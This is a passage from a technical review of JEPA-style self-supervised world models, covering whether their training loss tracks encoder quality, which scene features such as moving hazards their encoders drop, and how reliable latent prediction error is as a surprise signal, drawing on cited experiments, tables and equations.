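Balestriero and LeCun agree that the losses of recent JEPAs correlate poorly with performance, and say that these losses may not fall steadily during training. They claim that LeJEPA's loss is different. LeJEPA cuts several views from each image and trains the encoder to give them similar representations. As in LeWorldModel, the loss combines the prediction error, here weighted by 1 − λ, with SIGReg, weighted by λ.

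They trained many models with different learning rates, training lengths and values of λ, and ranked them by loss and by the accuracy of a linear probe. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was about 85%, and models with lower loss tended to have higher accuracy. The correlation rose to nearly 99% when they divided the loss by $\lambda^{0.4}$ to correct for λ's direct effect on the loss.

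These figures are impressive, and even 85% would make the loss useful for choosing between training runs. The 99% deserves more caution because finding the exponent 0.4 required labelled results, although the same value worked across several datasets and models. Classification accuracy is an average over common categories, much like how often a model gets the turn right, so a strong correlation with it tells us little about whether the model can predict the pedestrian.

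### A test with known factors

The correlation compares runs with different settings, so it doesn't show whether the loss would reveal a single run starting to get worse. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) tested this with synthetic images generated from three known factors, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its overall intensity, or energy. Each training pair was two grainy images with the same three factors but different random points. Kakati trained small encoders with a reduced version of LeJEPA and regularly checked how well a linear readout could recover the factors from the frozen representations.

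In nine of ten runs that differed only in random seed, the encoder learned the factors and then abruptly lost part of what it had learned. Some runs partly recovered, but none returned to its peak. Meanwhile, the loss kept trending down and RankMe rose. Kakati tracked 11 such label-free signals in a larger set of runs. On eight of them, the declining runs consistently scored better than the runs that did not decline. Standard alarm methods also did poorly. Even the best combination of signal and method, picked with hindsight, gave a timely alarm in only 9 of 26 declines.

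This matters in practice because developers often save copies of a model during training and use such signals to choose one. In the declining runs, the copy with the lowest loss was always one saved after the decline had begun. Its readability score, an average $R^2$ with a maximum of 1, was typically 0.21 below that of the best copy. The gap was just as large for copies chosen by RankMe or LiDAR and for the last copy saved.

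Kakati also trained a masked autoencoder on the same pictures. This generative model fills in hidden parts of an image, and all ten of its runs ended at their peak. This is direct evidence that a training objective based on observations can preserve features that a JEPA objective loses, though only for one kind of image.

Unlike the leaves, the factors were the same in both images of a pair, so the encoder had no obvious reason to drop any of them. But each encoder lost one combination of the factors, and in an untrained encoder this was close to the combination on which the two images agreed least. Dropping whatever the two images disagree on lowers the prediction error, so this combination may have been lost for the same reason as the leaves. Kakati suggests a related explanation, that easy features suppress harder ones, but notes that it does not explain why energy was part of the lost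 combination.

The experiment shows that a falling loss does not prove an encoder is keeping what it has learned. It does not refute the LeJEPA correlation, which is about choosing between runs. The experiment used small encoders and two views per image instead of the recommended ten, and when Kakati raised λ to the recommended value, only three of ten runs declined. The factors may also still be present in a form the readouts could not recover.

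Larger failures can be easier to see. *LeAVJEPA* (2026), which applies LeJEPA to video with sound, reports that setting λ too high left the prediction part of the loss at about 0.33 instead of falling towards 0.1. Probe accuracy was about 13% instead of 65–70%, so the loss correctly indicated a bad model, although the spread of the representations looked almost normal. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), a text JEPA's training loss fell while its effective rank on held-out text collapsed from about 4.7 to 1.6. Its loss on held-out text rose sharply too, so checking the model on new data would have given a warning. That check would probably not have helped Kakati, whose models saw freshly generated images in every round of training.

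Improving the anti-collapse term doesn't guarantee a better encoder either. LeJEPA applies SIGReg to the output of a small extra network, which developers discard after training. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that when researchers also applied SIGReg directly to the encoder's output, several statistics came closer to those of a bell curve, but accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points for a linear probe and 4.3 for a nearest-neighbor classifier.

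How good an encoder is also depends on what it is used for. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) compares LeJEPA encoders for data such as sensor readings with an untrained, random encoder. Without SIGReg, the trained encoder collapsed and classified with 31% accuracy, against 54% for the random one. With SIGReg at each of four weights, accuracy rose to 60% or 61%, but the encoder was worse than the random one at forecasting on all five forecasting datasets. A single loss value cannot reliably indicate performance on both tasks when training improves one and harms the other.

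## Does the encoder drop only noise, or also things that matter?

The loss does not show what an encoder has dropped, so researchers train JEPAs on artificial scenes whose contents they know, then use probes to check what the encoder has kept. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal, LeCun and colleagues, 2022) used scenes with a single moving dot. Each sequence had 17 frames, and the model received the dot's displacement at each step as the action. The background was noise, made of either random pixels or overlaid photographs. The noise changed every frame in some datasets and only between sequences in others. After training each model on a million sequences, the researchers froze it and trained a linear probe to recover the dot's position.

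When the noise changed in every frame, the JEPAs ignored it and kept the dot, as LeCun had hoped. Unlike a model trained to reconstruct the frames, they needed no retuning as the noise got brighter. When the noise stayed the same from frame to frame, the probe could no longer locate the dot from the JEPAs' representations. The reconstruction model still located it well in every condition up to a noise brightness of 1.5 relative to the dot. Replacing the noise with a second dot that never moved hurt the JEPAs in a similar way.

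Sobal and colleagues explain the failure by noting that an encoder could ignore the dot and still achieve zero loss. It could copy some values of the background into the representation instead. Like the width of the road at the fork, these values stay the same within a sequence but differ between sequences. They are also independent of each other, so the prediction error and both VICReg penalties are zero.

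The fixed background was perfectly predictable, unlike LeCun's leaves and ripples, so training did not push the encoder to drop it. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a JEPA trained on dash-cam video might likewise encode cloud patterns instead of the behaviour of other road users, but they did not test this.

### Why stable features have an advantage

In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism in deep linear networks, whose layers only compute weighted sums. This makes their training simple enough to analyse with equations. They found that JEPAs in this setting favour influential features, those with a high regression coefficient. A feature's regression coefficient is the covariance between its values in the context and in the target, divided by its variance in the context. If two features both have a covariance of 0.9, but variances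 of 1 and 4, their coefficients are 0.9 and 0.225. The JEPA is therefore biased against the second feature, which is noisier.

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, show how a similar bias arises at the start of training. Their linear JEPA begins close to collapse, and a direction in the data grows in the representation only if

$$\mu = \frac{c}{a} \cdot \frac{q}{p} > 1$$

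Here c is the covariance between context and target along that direction, and a is the variance in the context. So c/a is again a regression coefficient. The ratio q/p depends on the predictor. If q/p is 2, the two features above have μ = 1.8 and μ = 0.45, so the first grows and the second shrinks towards zero.

A fixed background's covariance equals its variance, so its coefficient is 1, while a feature that fluctuates around a constant average has a lower coefficient. The mechanism that protects a JEPA from noise therefore also favours Sobal and colleagues' fixed background over their dot.

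### Judging features together

These linear analyses assess each feature by how well it predicts its own future. By that measure, a traffic light whose next colour is unpredictable should disappear from the representation. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that this overlooks how features help predict one another. The light's current colour can be worth keeping because it helps predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off.

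Let $X_t$ be the whole observation at time t, S a set of features, and $Y_t(S)$ the values of those features. The anti-collapse term fixes how much entropy the representation must have, so only sets with that entropy are candidates. According to Levy and colleagues' proof, an ideally trained encoder represents the candidate set with the smallest value of

$$H(Y_{t+1}(S) \mid X_t) + I(X_t; Y_{t+1}(S) \mid Y_t(S))$$

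The first term, aleatoric uncertainty, is the uncertainty about the retained features' next values that remains even when the whole current observation is known. The second term, predictive leakage, is how much more the whole observation reveals about those next values than the retained features' current values do. It is positive when the encoder has dropped information that would help predict them. Levy and colleagues call the winning set the predictive closure, because its current values come closest to determining its own next values. The proof treats lower prediction error as equivalent to less uncertainty in bits, which is not true in general when error is measured as squared distance.

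An example shows why the features have to be judged as a set. Suppose a traffic light is red or green with equal probability at every step, independently of earlier steps. A cyclist rides at the next step if the light is green now, and otherwise stops. A leaf points up or down at random. The road is narrow or wide and the weather is dry or wet, and neither changes during a clip. Each feature has one bit of entropy, and the representation can hold two bits.

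| Retained features | Aleatoric uncertainty (bits) | Predictive leakage (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and leaf | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cyclist and leaf | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Light and cyclist | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Road width and weather | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On their own, the light, the cyclist and the leaf look equally bad, since none of them predicts its own next value. Together, though, the light and the cyclist have a sum of only 1 bit, because the light removes the uncertainty about the cyclist. An encoder choosing among the first three rows would therefore keep the light, even though its next colour is random. But the last row shows that if a scene contains enough unchanging detail to fill the representation, the encoder scores best by dropping both the light and the cyclist.

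The sum also depends on the time between t and t+1, which the designers choose. Suppose the light has a 1% chance of changing at each frame. It adds only 0.08 bits of uncertainty from one frame to the next, but 0.99 bits over 100 frames, almost as much as a fair coin. An encoder might therefore keep the light as a slow feature when the model predicts one frame ahead, but drop it as close to random when the model predicts 100 frames ahead.

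Levy and colleagues tested their account with collages of small photographs and a representation of only three numbers, which was too small to hold every feature. In one test, a two-coloured light appeared beside two images. At every step a new image replaced one of the two, and the researchers varied how often the light's colour determined which one was replaced. The light's next colour was always random, but probes read its current colour more accurately when it determined the replacement more often.

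Another collage contained two pairs of images. Within a pair, an image could move to its partner's position in the next frame. When the researchers made this copying more reliable in one pair, the representation shifted towards that pair and away from the other, which had not changed. Predictability also did not guarantee that the encoder would represent an image well. When the researchers enlarged a group of mutually predictive images from 2 to 16 while keeping its average predictability the same, probes read its images less and less accurately. At 16, the encoder represented a competing pair better.

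These interactions complicate LeCun's suggestion of adding prediction heads for important variables. Levy and colleagues added a training term that rewarded reconstruction of one image from one of two pairs. At the highest weight, probes could recover its partner almost as accurately as the rewarded image, although no term rewarded that. The images in the other pair tended to become harder to recover. This test used a single random seed. If the effect carries over to real video, a head that predicts the colour of the traffic light may also help the encoder keep information about the cyclist, but weaken information that nobody thought to protect.

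The experiments support the direction of each effect, but Levy and colleagues leave open how large the effects are in big JEPAs trained on natural video.

### Games in which the obstacles disappear

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) tested larger representations with three simple video games. In Pong, the agent moves two bats to hit a ball while a scoreboard changes slowly. In Dino, it jumps over a cactus, and in Golf, it steers a ball past moving obstacles. The researchers trained LeWorldModel and several other models on each game, then trained probes to recover the contents of the screen. The probes were six-layer networks, so they could find information that a linear probe would miss.

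The table gives the probes' error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The tuned version comes from a separate search for good training settings in each game.

| Feature | Untrained encoder | LeWorldModel, default | LeWorldModel, tuned | MotionJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: score | 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Pong: bats | 0.093 | 1.002 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
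| Pong: ball | 0.143 | 0.999 | 0.163 | 0.005 |
| Dino: clouds | 0.535 | 0.248 | 0.059 | 0.037 |
| Dino: cactus | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.990 | 0.011 |
| Golf: wood background | 0.653 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.033 |
| Golf: bar obstacles | 0.857 | 1.002 | 1.001 | 0.095 |
| Golf: cross obstacle | 0.296 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 0.083 |

With default settings, LeWorldModel's representation of Pong included the score but omitted the ball and bats entirely. Tuning restored the bats and most of the information about the ball, so losing the ball is not inevitable. Tuning brought no similar improvement in Golf, where the representation included the grain of the wood but none of the obstacles the player has to avoid.

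Training itself removed information. Probes could recover the ball slightly better from the representations of the untrained, randomly weighted encoder than from those of the tuned model. In Dino, the default model briefly learned the dinosaur's position, with the error falling to about 0.1 after 5,000 steps, but lost it by 20,000 steps. Karmann and colleagues report that this was not visible in the training loss.

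Lack of room is not an obvious explanation, since the representation had 192 numbers and each game's full state, leaving aside velocities, can be described with six to eight variables.

The omissions matter for planning. When Karmann and colleagues put a fixed wood texture behind four standard control tasks, LeWorldModel succeeded in 20.4% of attempts on average, compared with 81.8% for MotionJEPA. MotionJEPA adds a second encoder for the difference between two consecutive frames, and a training term that requires that encoder's output to be predictable from the two frames' representations, so an encoder that drops a moving object does worse on this term.

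Another fix trains the model to infer the agent's action from two consecutive frames. In Pong, this preserved the bats almost perfectly, with an error of 0.002, but lost the ball and the score. Such a model is good at representing what the agent controls but can miss other things, which are the source of many hazards.

In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure that they call physical representation laziness. They observed it in models whose regularisation had already prevented collapse, particularly in highly dynamic environments.

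### Hazards that are hard to predict, fast or rare

The Golf obstacles test fairly directly whether a JEPA can lose moving hazards. The closest test for hazards that are hard to predict is in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026). Its images were 12 by 12 pixels, with a fully predictable background of moving stripes. An easily visible patch in one corner took one of two states at random at every step, which made it impossible to predict. The agent earned a reward only if its action matched the patch, so the patch's state was all it needed to know.

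A linear probe read the patch from the JEPA's representations with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and from a reconstruction model's representations with 100% accuracy. The JEPA's effective rank was around 40, so its representations had not collapsed. Enlarging the representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the accuracy only from 51% to 56%. Adding reward labels for 5% of the training steps raised it to 100%.

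Pendharkar attributes the loss to unpredictability, and another experiment supports this. In a similar environment, the probe identified the patch perfectly from the JEPA's representation when the patch never changed, but with only 61% accuracy when it was random. However, unpredictability cannot be the whole explanation. In another variant, the agent's actions switched the patch on and off, and the predictor received those actions. The patch's next state therefore followed from its current state and the action, yet the probe's accuracy was again 51%. The moving stripes were just as predictable and may have filled the representation on their own.

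Levy and colleagues' account is consistent with Pendharkar's main result, since the patch carried no information about any other feature. Many real hazards differ from the patch in two ways. A pedestrian on the road makes drivers brake, so an encoder that represents the cars' movements may be more likely to represent the pedestrian too. A pedestrian also usually stays in view for many frames, which makes it a slow feature for a model that predicts one frame ahead. Both differences suggest that the random patch overstates the risk that an encoder will drop ordinary pedestrians. They are less reassuring for hazards that appear suddenly or for models that predict several seconds ahead.

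None of these experiments involves a rare hazard. Pendharkar's patch spent half the time in each of its two states, and the obstacles in Golf are a regular part of the game. In Levy and colleagues' sum, a rare event has little effect either way. A pedestrian who appears in 1 clip out of 100 adds at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty, and representing the pedestrian can remove at most 0.08 bits of leakage about what the cars will do. Other influences, such as SIGReg's penalty on extreme values, could then easily determine whether the encoder keeps the pedestrian. A direct test would insert rare but important events into natural video and probe a large pretrained JEPA for them. Pendharkar used no large pretrained models and names V-JEPA 2-AC as a natural next subject.

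### When a JEPA provably keeps everything

The best theoretical evidence on the other side comes from Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, they prove that under certain assumptions, a perfectly trained LeJEPA recovers every variable of the world that produced the images. In their model, a list of hidden variables z, such as positions and colours, determines each observation. Between two views, each variable changes according to

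$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the old and new values.

Because LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint fixes the variance, making the two views' representations as similar as possible amounts to maximising the correlation between them. Any number in the representation is some function of z, which we can split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If these parts account for shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \ldots$ of its variance, its correlation between the views is

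$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \cdots \le \rho$$

Since ρ is below 1, any nonlinear part lowers the correlation, so only a linear function reaches the maximum. The Gaussian constraint also prevents the encoder from using the same variable twice, so the whole representation must be a rotation of z, possibly with a reflection.

A rotation can mix the variables, but it loses no information. *DSReg* (2026), which proposes a way to recover the variables one by one, notes that LeJEPA guarantees recovery only up to a rotation. A linear probe could still find the pedestrian, but no single number in the representation has to correspond to it.

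The proof depends on assumptions that the fork does not satisfy:

| Assumption | What violates it at the fork |
|---|---|
| The variables are independent, and so are their changes | A pedestrian makes drivers brake |
| The variables have the same distribution in both views | The car is always before the fork in the first clip and past it in the second |
| Chance adds noise of the same size whatever the current state | A car's direction is much less certain at the fork than on a straight road |
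| Every variable follows a bell curve | A pedestrian is either present or absent |
| Every variable has the same correlation ρ between views | The width of the road stays the same while leaves flutter |
| The representation has exactly as many numbers as the world has variables | Nobody knows how many variables a street scene has |
| The observation determines every variable | A van hides a pedestrian |

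The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible solution. A second version bounds the error when training is only nearly successful, but it still assumes a Gaussian world. A third result is that, among worlds that satisfy the first three assumptions, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery of the variables.

Still, the theorem holds for any ρ between 0 and 1, so in principle a LeJEPA recovers even variables that are barely predictable. Low predictability alone does not make an encoder drop a feature. There must also be something more predictable to encode instead, which the theorem rules out by assuming that all the variables have the same ρ.

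This changes when the variables have unequal correlations between views. Suppose a slow variable has a correlation of 0.99 and a fast one has 0.5. By the same formula, a quadratic function of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.98, a cubic one has 0.97, and the first 68 such functions all have higher correlations than the fast variable. If training only required the numbers in a representation to vary and to be uncorrelated, as VICReg does, an encoder could fill 68 numbers with functions of the slow variable and do better on the training objective than if it included the fast one. This could explain how Pong's score displaced the ball from a 192-number representation. SIGReg should make this harder, because these functions do not follow a bell curve, but training satisfies SIGReg only approximately. Karmann and colleagues did not test this explanation.

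Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero also tested their theory on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they generated the joint angles according to their assumptions, with ρ = 0.99, a linear probe recovered the angles with an $R^2$ of 0.95. They then used recordings of the arm performing a task. When the paired images were one frame apart, the $R^2$ was 0.71 for one joint and about zero for the other, but when they were eight frames apart, it was about 0.8 for both. This fits Levy and colleagues' point that the time step affects which features the encoder keeps, but the recordings violated several of the theory's assumptions, so other causes are possible.

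In another experiment, the world had eight variables and the encoder's representation had room for fewer. The encoder recovered as many variables as would fit and mostly lost the others, rather than representing all eight imprecisely. The paper leaves open what determines which variables the encoder keeps. An encoder with too little room may therefore lose a hazard almost completely while representing the rest of the scene very well.

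### Detail that survives

Trained JEPAs often retain a lot of information that they were not explicitly trained to keep. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero trained a LeJEPA encoder on ordinary photographs, then used linear probes to predict annotated properties such as an object's pose from its representations. The probes' average accuracy was 67.7%, which is far from perfect but higher than the 58.9% for DINO, another self-supervised method trained on the same photographs, and the 55.5% for probes applied directly to the pixels.

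Simple control tasks give higher figures. In the blog post *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, orikabeli describes training small networks to read the positions of an arm and a block, and the block's angle, from a JEPA's representations. Every readout had an $R^2$ of at least 0.984 on test images. orikabeli also trained a decoder to turn the representations into pictures, as Maes and colleagues did for LeWorldModel. The readouts are better evidence than the pictures, because a decoder that has seen many similar scenes can fill in typical details that the representation lacks.

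The backgrounds probably explain much of the difference between these results and the lost obstacles in Golf. The standard LeWorldModel tasks have no fixed or slowly changing visual features that differ between recordings, so the encoder has little to represent besides the arm and the block. One of these tasks, PushT, also has an arm and a block, and when Karmann and colleagues replaced its white background with a wood texture, LeWorldModel's success rate was 4%, compared with 78.4% for MotionJEPA. Good readouts on a plain background are therefore weak evidence about what the same training would preserve in a street scene with buildings, parked cars and clouds.

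## Does prediction error in representation space show when the model is wrong?

Once an outcome is visible, a JEPA can encode it and measure how far its prediction was from that encoding. Researchers often call this prediction error "surprise". *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) used it to test what V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, had learned about physics. When the error is measured repeatedly throughout a video, a peak should mark a moment when the prediction failed.

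The error has an obvious limit, which is that it doesn't exist until the outcome does. If a model predicts that a car will stay on the road and the car skids, the error rises during the skid, not before it. Planning makes this worse. A planner compares hundreds of imagined action sequences and carries out at most one of them, so nearly all of its predictions never meet an outcome. (Detectors that score a prediction in advance come later.)

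A late alarm could still stop a robot after its first wrong step, or select recordings for engineers to review. For this to work, prediction error has to be high when the model is wrong and low when it is right.

### Why measure surprise in representation space?

*Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) uses rustling leaves to argue against measuring surprise in pixels. A pixel-based error would always be high near a tree, even though leaves in the wind are neither surprising nor memorable to someone who has seen them before. V-JEPA 2's encoder should ignore the leaves, so the error in its representation space can rise in response to real events instead.

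Gorlo and colleagues used this idea to decide which moments a robot should store in memory. Their score doesn't use V-JEPA 2's predictor, which did not learn to predict strictly forwards in time. Instead, it compares each new representation z with the previous 64:

$$s = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{|z_d - \mu_d|}{\sigma_d}$$

D is the number of components in the representation, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the recent mean and standard deviation of component d. If a component has recently averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and is now 3, it contributes 2 to the average. The robot stores a short episode when the score peaks above a threshold.

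With these episodes, the system answered 79.6% of questions about the robot's experience correctly. It answered 76.1% when it stored the same number of episodes at fixed intervals or at random, and 71.1% when it stored none. So changes in V-JEPA 2's representations help pick out moments that people later ask about. But a big change in a scene is not the same as a wrong prediction, and the comparison did not include a surprise score based on pixels.

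The score also cannot respond to anything important that the encoder drops along with the leaves.

### Impossible videos

The standard test of surprise is the violation-of-expectation experiment from developmental psychology, in which researchers show infants two similar scenes, one physically impossible, and measure which they look at longer. Garrido and colleagues adapted this to test models on pairs of videos that differ in a single event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side in one video but never reappears in the other. The model gets a pair right if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

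V-JEPA was trained only on natural videos, not on any of the test material. It was right on 98% of the pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. The researchers applied the same method to VideoMAEv2, a generative model that fills in hidden pixels. They also showed the pairs to two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked which video was impossible. All three did only marginally better than untrained networks.

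This is the best evidence that errors in representation space can be more informative than errors in pixels, but the comparison has weaknesses. VideoMAEv2 had different training data, and the researchers chose the number of context frames that gave the highest accuracy for each model and physical property. Every model got the same advantage, but the results show each error signal at its best, and someone running a robot would not know the best setting in advance.

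V-JEPA's accuracy also depended on the kind of event. A smaller version did far better than untrained networks on objects that vanish (86% against 51% on IntPhys) and on objects that lack support (98% against 58% on GRASP). It showed no significant gain on solidity (the principle that objects can't pass through each other) or on collisions, both of which matter a great deal to a robot that handles objects. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate was too low, or that such interactions were too rare in the training videos.

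V-JEPA may also have succeeded on some pairs without any grasp of physics. An object that teleports breaks a physical law, but it also moves in a way almost never seen in ordinary video. In a conference abstract, *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tried to separate physical violations from unusual motion by flipping and reversing the benchmark videos. A left-right flip leaves the physics intact, while an upside-down or time-reversed video can show objects falling upwards. All three changes preserve the statistics of motion. On GRASP, V-JEPA's error responded to the upside-down and reversed videos and not to the left-right flips, as it should. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA had scored 98%, the pattern was the opposite.

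### A harder benchmark

Some of the same researchers then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which uses photorealistic scenes where objects stay out of view for longer, sometimes because the camera turns away. The table gives each model's accuracy on the old and new benchmarks.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Representations | 98.3% | 53.8% |
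| V-JEPA 2 | Representations | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | Compressed video codes | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Humans | | | 96.4% |

The new figures are close to chance, even though Bordes and colleagues report each model's best result from about a dozen settings. They suspect that memory is a major cause, because a model that processes a few seconds at a time can lose track of a hidden object. If so, the error stays low when the ball fails to return from behind the screen because the model has no record of the ball and makes no definite prediction about it.

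The IntPhys results also weaken the case for predicting in representation space over using a generative model, because Cosmos, a generative model, came within two percentage points of V-JEPA 2.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested three JEPAs and a pixel-predicting model on IntPhys 2 and found accuracies between 50% and 54%. One of the JEPAs had learned from 472 hours of video from cameras on young children's heads. They also plotted the error frame by frame for two pairs of videos. The curves for the possible and impossible versions rose and fell together, with no clear peak at the impossible event. When the curves are this similar, a little noise can determine which average is higher. Two pairs are too few to show how common this problem is.

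### From matched pairs to an alarm

Prediction error could score perfectly on matched pairs and still be a poor alarm. Videos with more motion or clutter are harder to predict. This difficulty is the same for both videos in a matched pair, so it cancels out when their errors are compared. An alarm must work from a single video, so it needs a fixed threshold that suits both easy and hard scenes.

Suppose that the errors for possible videos are spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.60, depending on the scene, and that an impossible event always adds 0.02. The error then ranks every pair correctly. But the errors for impossible videos lie between 0.32 and 0.62, so the two ranges overlap almost completely. The best threshold gives a balanced accuracy of only 53%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the possible videos that the alarm correctly passes and the impossible videos that it correctly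 flags. Guessing gives 50%.)

A deployed robot never sees a matched version of what just happened, so it faces the harder task of judging a single video. Bordes and colleagues found that accuracy on IntPhys 2 was nearer to chance for single videos than for pairs. On the original IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues did better on single videos by using the highest error in each video instead of the average, which makes sense if the impossible event is brief.

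### A platform and a gap

In the preprint *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) designed a test that separates how an object moves from whether its motion obeys the laws of physics. In their simulated videos, a ball falls towards a platform that is either solid or has a gap. The ball then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling.

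| | The ball stops | The ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Lawful | Unlawful: it passes through the platform |
| Gap | Unlawful: it hangs in mid-air | Lawful |

The same motion is therefore physically possible in one setting and impossible in the other. The researchers varied the ball's size, position and colour and the camera angle to make 256 configurations, and rendered each in all four versions. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each video and predicted the representations of the next three. The ball had not yet reached the platform in that first second, so for a given setting the model received the same input and made the same prediction whether the ball later stopped or fell. Any difference in error between the two outcomes therefore came from what happened after the first second.

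On average, the error was higher when the ball stopped, whether the platform was solid or had a gap. As a result, the unlawful videos had a higher average error than the lawful ones when there was a gap (by 0.0069) and a lower one when the platform was solid (by 0.0067). Both differences were far larger than chance would explain. Averaging them would have given a result near zero and hidden both effects.

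Hristov and colleagues then chose the threshold that worked best on 24 separate configurations and applied it to the 256.

| Setting | Lawful clips flagged | Unlawful clips missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 46% | 27.1% |
| Gap | 38% | 1% | 80.7% |
| Both | 69% | 23% | 53.9% |

Every ball that landed normally on the solid platform set off the alarm. Reversing the alarm in that setting would raise balanced accuracy from 27% to 73%, but this would require already knowing whether the platform was solid and what that implied for the ball, and the alarm was supposed to test that knowledge.

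The false alarms would be an even bigger problem in practice, because the events worth flagging are rare. Suppose 1 clip in 100 contains one. At the overall rates in the table, 10,000 clips would produce about 77 correct alarms and 6,800 false ones. Only 1.1% of the alarms would be correct, which is hardly better than picking clips at random.

However, real objects always obey physics, so a large error in the real world can never mean that physics has failed. V-JEPA 2 may plausibly have predicted that the ball would keep falling regardless of the platform, in which case the high error for a normal landing correctly indicated that the model had made a mistake. The experiment doesn't establish this, since a stopped ball might have a higher error for some other reason, such as its position in the frame. But it shows why violation tests are an indirect way to study the question here. These tests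 measure whether the error detects strange events, which works only if the model's predictions are right. If the model wrongly predicts that balls fall through platforms, a ball that does so can produce a low error.

The test also covers just one kind of scene, with simple graphics and few colours. Hristov and colleagues do not claim that the error would be equally unreliable on real video.

### Still frames, colours and wrong actions

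V-JEPA 2 tended to have a larger prediction error on still clips than on moving ones, so a large error does not always mean that the model mispredicted an event. Hristov and colleagues tested this with 192 simulated videos of objects that collide, topple or fall into water. They cut the videos into 16-frame windows and made still versions of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame. In an average video, about 84% of the original windows had an error no higher than the average of their still versions.

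This may partly reflect unfamiliarity, since real videos are almost never still. The scoring method also let the encoder see all 16 frames before the predictor received its share, so it did not measure true forecasting. Even so, a camera that freezes could raise the error for reasons unrelated to any event in the scene. Changing the colours or darkening the picture throughout a clip lowered the error slightly.

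The average prediction error rose in all three models when the researchers gave them the wrong action. LeWorldModel, DINO-WM, and JEPA-WM each predict the result of an action, and the last two use the same frozen image encoder. The researchers kept the real outcome fixed and gave each predictor the reverse of the action that had produced it. The result is useful for robotics because a motor that moves the wrong way creates the same kind of mismatch.

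An operator would still have trouble interpreting a rise in prediction error. In PushT, a task with an arm and a block, a colour change that altered the image about as much as the action did raised DINO-WM's error by 0.050, while reversing the action raised it by 0.003. For JEPA-WM the figures were 0.017 and 0.003. A sudden colour change is arguably surprising in itself, so the higher error was not necessarily a mistake. But an operator who saw only the error could easily mistake a change in lighting for a faulty motor, or overlook a faulty motor because its effect on the error is so much smaller.

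### Does the representation contain more than the error reveals?

Prediction error could be a weak sign of the model's mistakes because the model encodes little about physics, or because the error poorly reflects what is encoded. Hristov and colleagues looked for information about physics directly by training linear probes to classify IntPhys 2 clips as possible or impossible and testing them on scenes not used in training. As a control, they did the same with simple pixel statistics, such as average colours and differences between frames.

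| What the probe read | Possible or impossible? | Which colour or brightness change? |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2's representations | 57.9% | 97.7% |
| VideoMAE 2's representations | 49.2% | 95.3% |
| Pixel statistics | 50.0% | 79.1% |

Guessing gives 50% in the first column and 25% in the second, where the probe had to pick between four versions of each clip's appearance. The probe found some information about physical possibility in V-JEPA 2's representations but none in the pixel-trained model's. That favours V-JEPA 2, although the two models also differ in architecture and training data. The advantage was smaller on unaltered clips, where V-JEPA 2 scored 54.8%, not clearly better than the pixel statistics.

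A linear probe does not find much information about these scenes in V-JEPA 2's representations beyond what the prediction error already reflects, though a more powerful probe might find more. On IntPhys 2, at least, better training would probably help more than a better way to calculate surprise.

### Errors that matter for planning

A planner has to choose actions before their outcomes are known, so developers may use the average error from earlier tests to decide whether to trust its predictions, but a low average is not enough to justify that trust. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the anti-collapse term from LeWorldModel cut its prediction error by a factor of about 10,000 but also lowered its success rate on every task. Collapse is an extreme case, but the paper also reports a related problem in models that had not collapsed.

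A planner only needs to know which action is best, so it depends on the differences between predictions. Suppose it considers K actions from the same starting point. Let $e_j$ be the error for action j, which is the predicted representation minus the representation of what that action would really lead to, and let m be the average of these errors over all K actions. Then the average squared error splits into two parts:

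$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|e_j\|^2 = \|m\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|e_j - m\|^2$$

The first part is an error shared by all the actions. The second is an error in how the actions differ from each other.

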